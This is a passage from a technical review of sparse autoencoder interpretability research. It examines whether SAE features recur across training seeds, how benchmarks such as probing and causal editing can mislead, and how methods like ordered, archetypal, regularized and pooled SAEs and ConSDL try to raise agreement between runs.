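Probing measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing transfers selected feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

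The widely quoted comparison uses whichever restricted SAE scored best on each measure. No single restricted SAE matches full training on every measure, and the fully frozen decoder is clearly worse at editing. Across the study's settings, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. These tests used only three seeds, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of equal performance. Still, the soft-frozen result casts doubt on inferring from successful editing that the network uses an SAE's exact directions. The study presents its results as a criticism of the benchmarks rather than a judgment on SAEs.

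The study does not compare seeds in these experiments, but a short calculation suggests that soft-frozen decoders would show low agreement between seeds. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given target has a cosine of about 0.10 with it, an angle of 84°. The constraint allows a turn of up to 37°, which would bring that direction to 47° from the target, a cosine of 0.68. If two runs both turned as far as they could towards the same target, their features would have a cosine of only about $0.68^2 = 0.46$ with each other, so hardly any would match at a cosine threshold of 0.7. Recurrence across seeds therefore adds information that the benchmarks miss, although it does not show what the network does with a direction.

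Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the directions that generated the data, either. The same study generated data from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; BatchTopK found three with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. When frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common directions.

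TopK's success did not extend to Gemma, where its restricted versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones. TopK also failed badly in the larger settings of *Beyond SAEs*. Results on synthetic data so far do not justify trusting any SAE type in general.

### Whether features that do not recur are real

Structure that does not recur is not necessarily an artefact. On synthetic data, the oversized SAEs of Song and colleagues recovered the true directions well but agreed much less with one another.

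Gerasimov and colleagues looked for evidence in GPT-2 by assembling dictionaries from several runs. They pooled the features of all the source SAEs, keeping a feature only if its cosine similarity with every feature already kept was below 0.7. From this pool, they built new SAEs of 16,384 features and trained them for about 2 million tokens. One version used the features that reappeared most often, another used those that reappeared least often, and a third used a random sample.

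The version with the most reproducible features reached nearly the same explained variance as an ordinary SAE, while the version with the least reproducible ones did worse than an SAE trained for equally long from random weights. This confirms that unstable features reconstruct little by themselves. But they occupy fewer dimensions than stable features, so a dictionary made only of them would reconstruct poorly even if each direction were real.

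The change in the reproducible features during the extra training is more telling. In the run that Gerasimov and colleagues show, these features all started with a reappearance probability of around 0.3 or more, and some moved to directions with a lower probability. If rare directions were only leftovers from a random start, training that began without them should not have produced any. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that such directions can help reconstruction.

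The result is suggestive, but explained variance rose for the dictionary as a whole, and the paper doesn't report how much the moved features contributed. Some may simply have drifted during a short, noisy stretch of training. Returning the moved features to their earlier directions and measuring the change in error would show whether their movement contributed to the rise.

*PhysSAE*, a study of physics networks, seems to offer a more direct counterexample. It trained small networks to solve six differential equations, then trained three SAEs of 512 features on each network's 128-unit last hidden layer. The SAEs learned mostly different features, with an average matched cosine of 0.35 and only 1% to 2% of features above 0.7. Yet the study reports that removing a feature changes the solution in a small region of space and time, and that this localisation is stable. It concludes that localisation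 is a property of the network rather than of any one dictionary.

The evidence does not support that conclusion. The reported stability is across separately trained physics networks, so it does not show what happens when only the SAE changes. The text reports a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the table it cites lists spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which seem to include differences between concepts.

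Localisation would also be likely in any sparse dictionary. Only a linear readout follows the hidden layer, so removing feature $k$ changes the output at each point by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{out}\,d_k),$$

where $d_k$ is the feature's decoder direction and $W_{out}$ holds the readout weights. The second factor is constant. The change is therefore confined to wherever the feature fires, and SAE training favours features that fire in few places. Principal components, which the study uses for comparison, are active almost everywhere.

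The dictionaries may also differ because training was short. With 16,000 training points in batches of 8,192, the SAEs received about 1,200 updates. The formula for random directions gives best matches of up to about 0.31 for 512 features in 128 dimensions, so an average of 0.35 is barely above chance. Liu's experiments showed that reconstruction can converge long before directions do. Longer training might have made these dictionaries agree much better, and the study would then not be an example of real structure that fails to recur.

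### Ways to raise agreement and what they cost

Researchers have changed SAE training in several ways to make runs agree more closely. Whether the extra agreement is evidence about the network depends on how each method produces it.

The linear autoencoder shows that structure can recur across runs without being structure of the network. Its loss determines a subspace but not the directions in it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier remedy called nested dropout, which trains the autoencoder to reconstruct the data from its first feature alone, from its first two, and so on. If the directions must be perpendicular, every run then finds the principal components in order of variance. The runs agree only because those axes minimize the new loss, and nothing about the network makes the axes of greatest variance its concepts.

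Ordered SAEs extend nested dropout to sparse dictionaries. Wang and colleagues prove that, for data built exactly from sufficiently distinct sparse directions, the best ordered SAE recovers those directions from most to least common. The last step of the proof assumes this order instead of deriving it from the loss. Fixing the order cannot by itself raise a matching score, because matching ignores how features are numbered, so any gain must come from how the new loss changes training.

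In the synthetic test above, the gain was large and included better recovery. The results on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. Ordered SAEs placed matching features in more similar positions than Matryoshka SAEs did, and their earliest features agreed better. Random-group Matryoshka SAEs overtook them in agreement somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 of the 4,096 features. Overall, ordered SAEs had lower agreement and slightly worse reconstruction than random-group Matryoshka SAEs.

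In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a matched cosine of only about 0.5 between ordinary TopK SAEs trained on the vision model DINOv2. Their alternative, the archetypal SAE, restricts each direction to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages.

They report that stability is much better and that the relaxed version reconstructs as well as ordinary SAEs. But *Ablating Archetypes* found that the compared runs had started from the same dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text and could not get competitive reconstruction. Even with independent starts, the constraint would produce some agreement, because averages of the same activations tend towards their common mean. The appropriate chance level would be the agreement between dictionaries made of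 random weighted averages of those activations.

A penalty on the size of the weights raises agreement by shrinking the dictionary. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added one to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Decoder directions have a fixed length, so the penalty acts on the encoder, and features that contribute little fade out. The share of live features that met the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the 16,384 features were still alive, so the number of shared features rose from fewer than 330 to about 600.

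The average best cosine without the penalty was also unusually low, at most 0.32, while Lim and colleagues' SAEs on nearly the same model reached 0.79. The study suggests that much of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size, but it did not include an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 features for comparison.

Its other main result, that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts instead of 6.3%, depends on which features are counted. Of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, 115 had no valid description and were excluded. Counting them as failures would lower the rate from 13.0% to 8.0%.

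ConSDL has better evidence that its gains are real. In *Beyond SAEs*, it recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, including those where ordinary SAEs failed. The study attributes part of that failure to the SAE encoder, which estimates activations in a single step. Keeping a trained ReLU dictionary fixed and optimising the activations for each input raised their correlation with the true ones from 0.83 to 0.98. The same procedure hardly helped when the dictionary was badly wrong, so better activations have to be used during training, while the directions are being learned.

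On real activations, ConSDL's advantage is smaller. Averaged over two vision and two language models, agreement across seeds was 0.84 for its features, only 1.9% above the strongest alternative, and 0.78 for their activations, 13.3% above. ConSDL also reproduced clusters of features better than other methods, as expected from the results for single features. Each training step needs many iterations, whereas an SAE needs one pass. The study tested only small models, so it does not establish that the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

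Pooling combines features from several training runs without changing the training objective. The pooled SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues had far fewer unstable features at nearly the same explained variance. Its probing score rose from 0.656 to 0.673 and its description score from 0.818 to 0.850, while its scores on two tests of removing specific information fell slightly. Because Gerasimov and colleagues selected features that recur across runs, the stability of those features is not further evidence that they belong to the network. Pooling is a convenient way to collect recurrent features, but it omits many of the rarer directions that single runs find.

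### Consistency as a standard

Song and colleagues argue, partly for practical reasons, that researchers should report agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction and sparsity whenever they evaluate SAEs. Describing features takes a lot of work, which has to be redone if the next dictionary differs. A circuit built from features that appear in only one run is hard for others to replicate. Steering, unlearning and the exchange of features between dictionaries all assume that the feature is well defined. When training data is private, recurrence is one of the few checks outsiders have on a published explanation.

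They also see agreement as a guide to settings that can't be chosen by reconstruction quality. Reconstruction keeps improving as more features become active, but in their synthetic tests agreement falls when the number of active features is too high or too low. On Pythia-160M, matched features with similar directions also had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the features' descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58, and at 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

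Their theoretical argument is weaker. A theorem on sparse coding guarantees a unique dictionary when an SAE reconstructs perfectly with exactly $k$ features per input and no two sparse combinations give the same vector. But real SAEs leave 10% or more of the variance unexplained. The theorem as they state it also needs a special set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ activations, which is about $10^{200}$ for 16,384 features with 32 active.

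The opposing view is that there is no single correct dictionary to converge on. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list. Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary width yields unique, complete and indivisible units. Bhalla and colleagues hold that a concept with several dimensions has several valid sets of directions, so differences between seeds are expected. On this view, a method that made every run choose the same three directions in an evenly filled plane would raise the stability score without revealing anything more about the plane.

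Song and colleagues reply that stable parts make even a merely useful decomposition more useful, and that claims about causes or safety need a measured degree of stability. They accept that perfect agreement on every feature may not be achievable.

Researchers need a shared dictionary to reuse feature descriptions and replicate circuits, whether or not it is the only correct one. But agreement between runs does not by itself show that they have recovered the network's own features. That inference assumes that there is one correct dictionary to recover and that the runs do not share errors.

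If a standard relied on one score, methods could also raise it without capturing the network's structure any better, by duplicating features, using a smaller dictionary or adding an arbitrary preference to the loss. Reporting the number of distinct live features and the reconstruction error alongside the score would reveal the first two. An arbitrary preference is harder to detect because it shows up only in tests against known directions or against the network's behaviour.

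Song and colleagues list measures of subspace agreement and functional agreement among those still to be developed. Under such measures, two runs that describe the same plane using different directions would count as agreeing about the plane. On the opposing view, that is all we should expect the runs to share.
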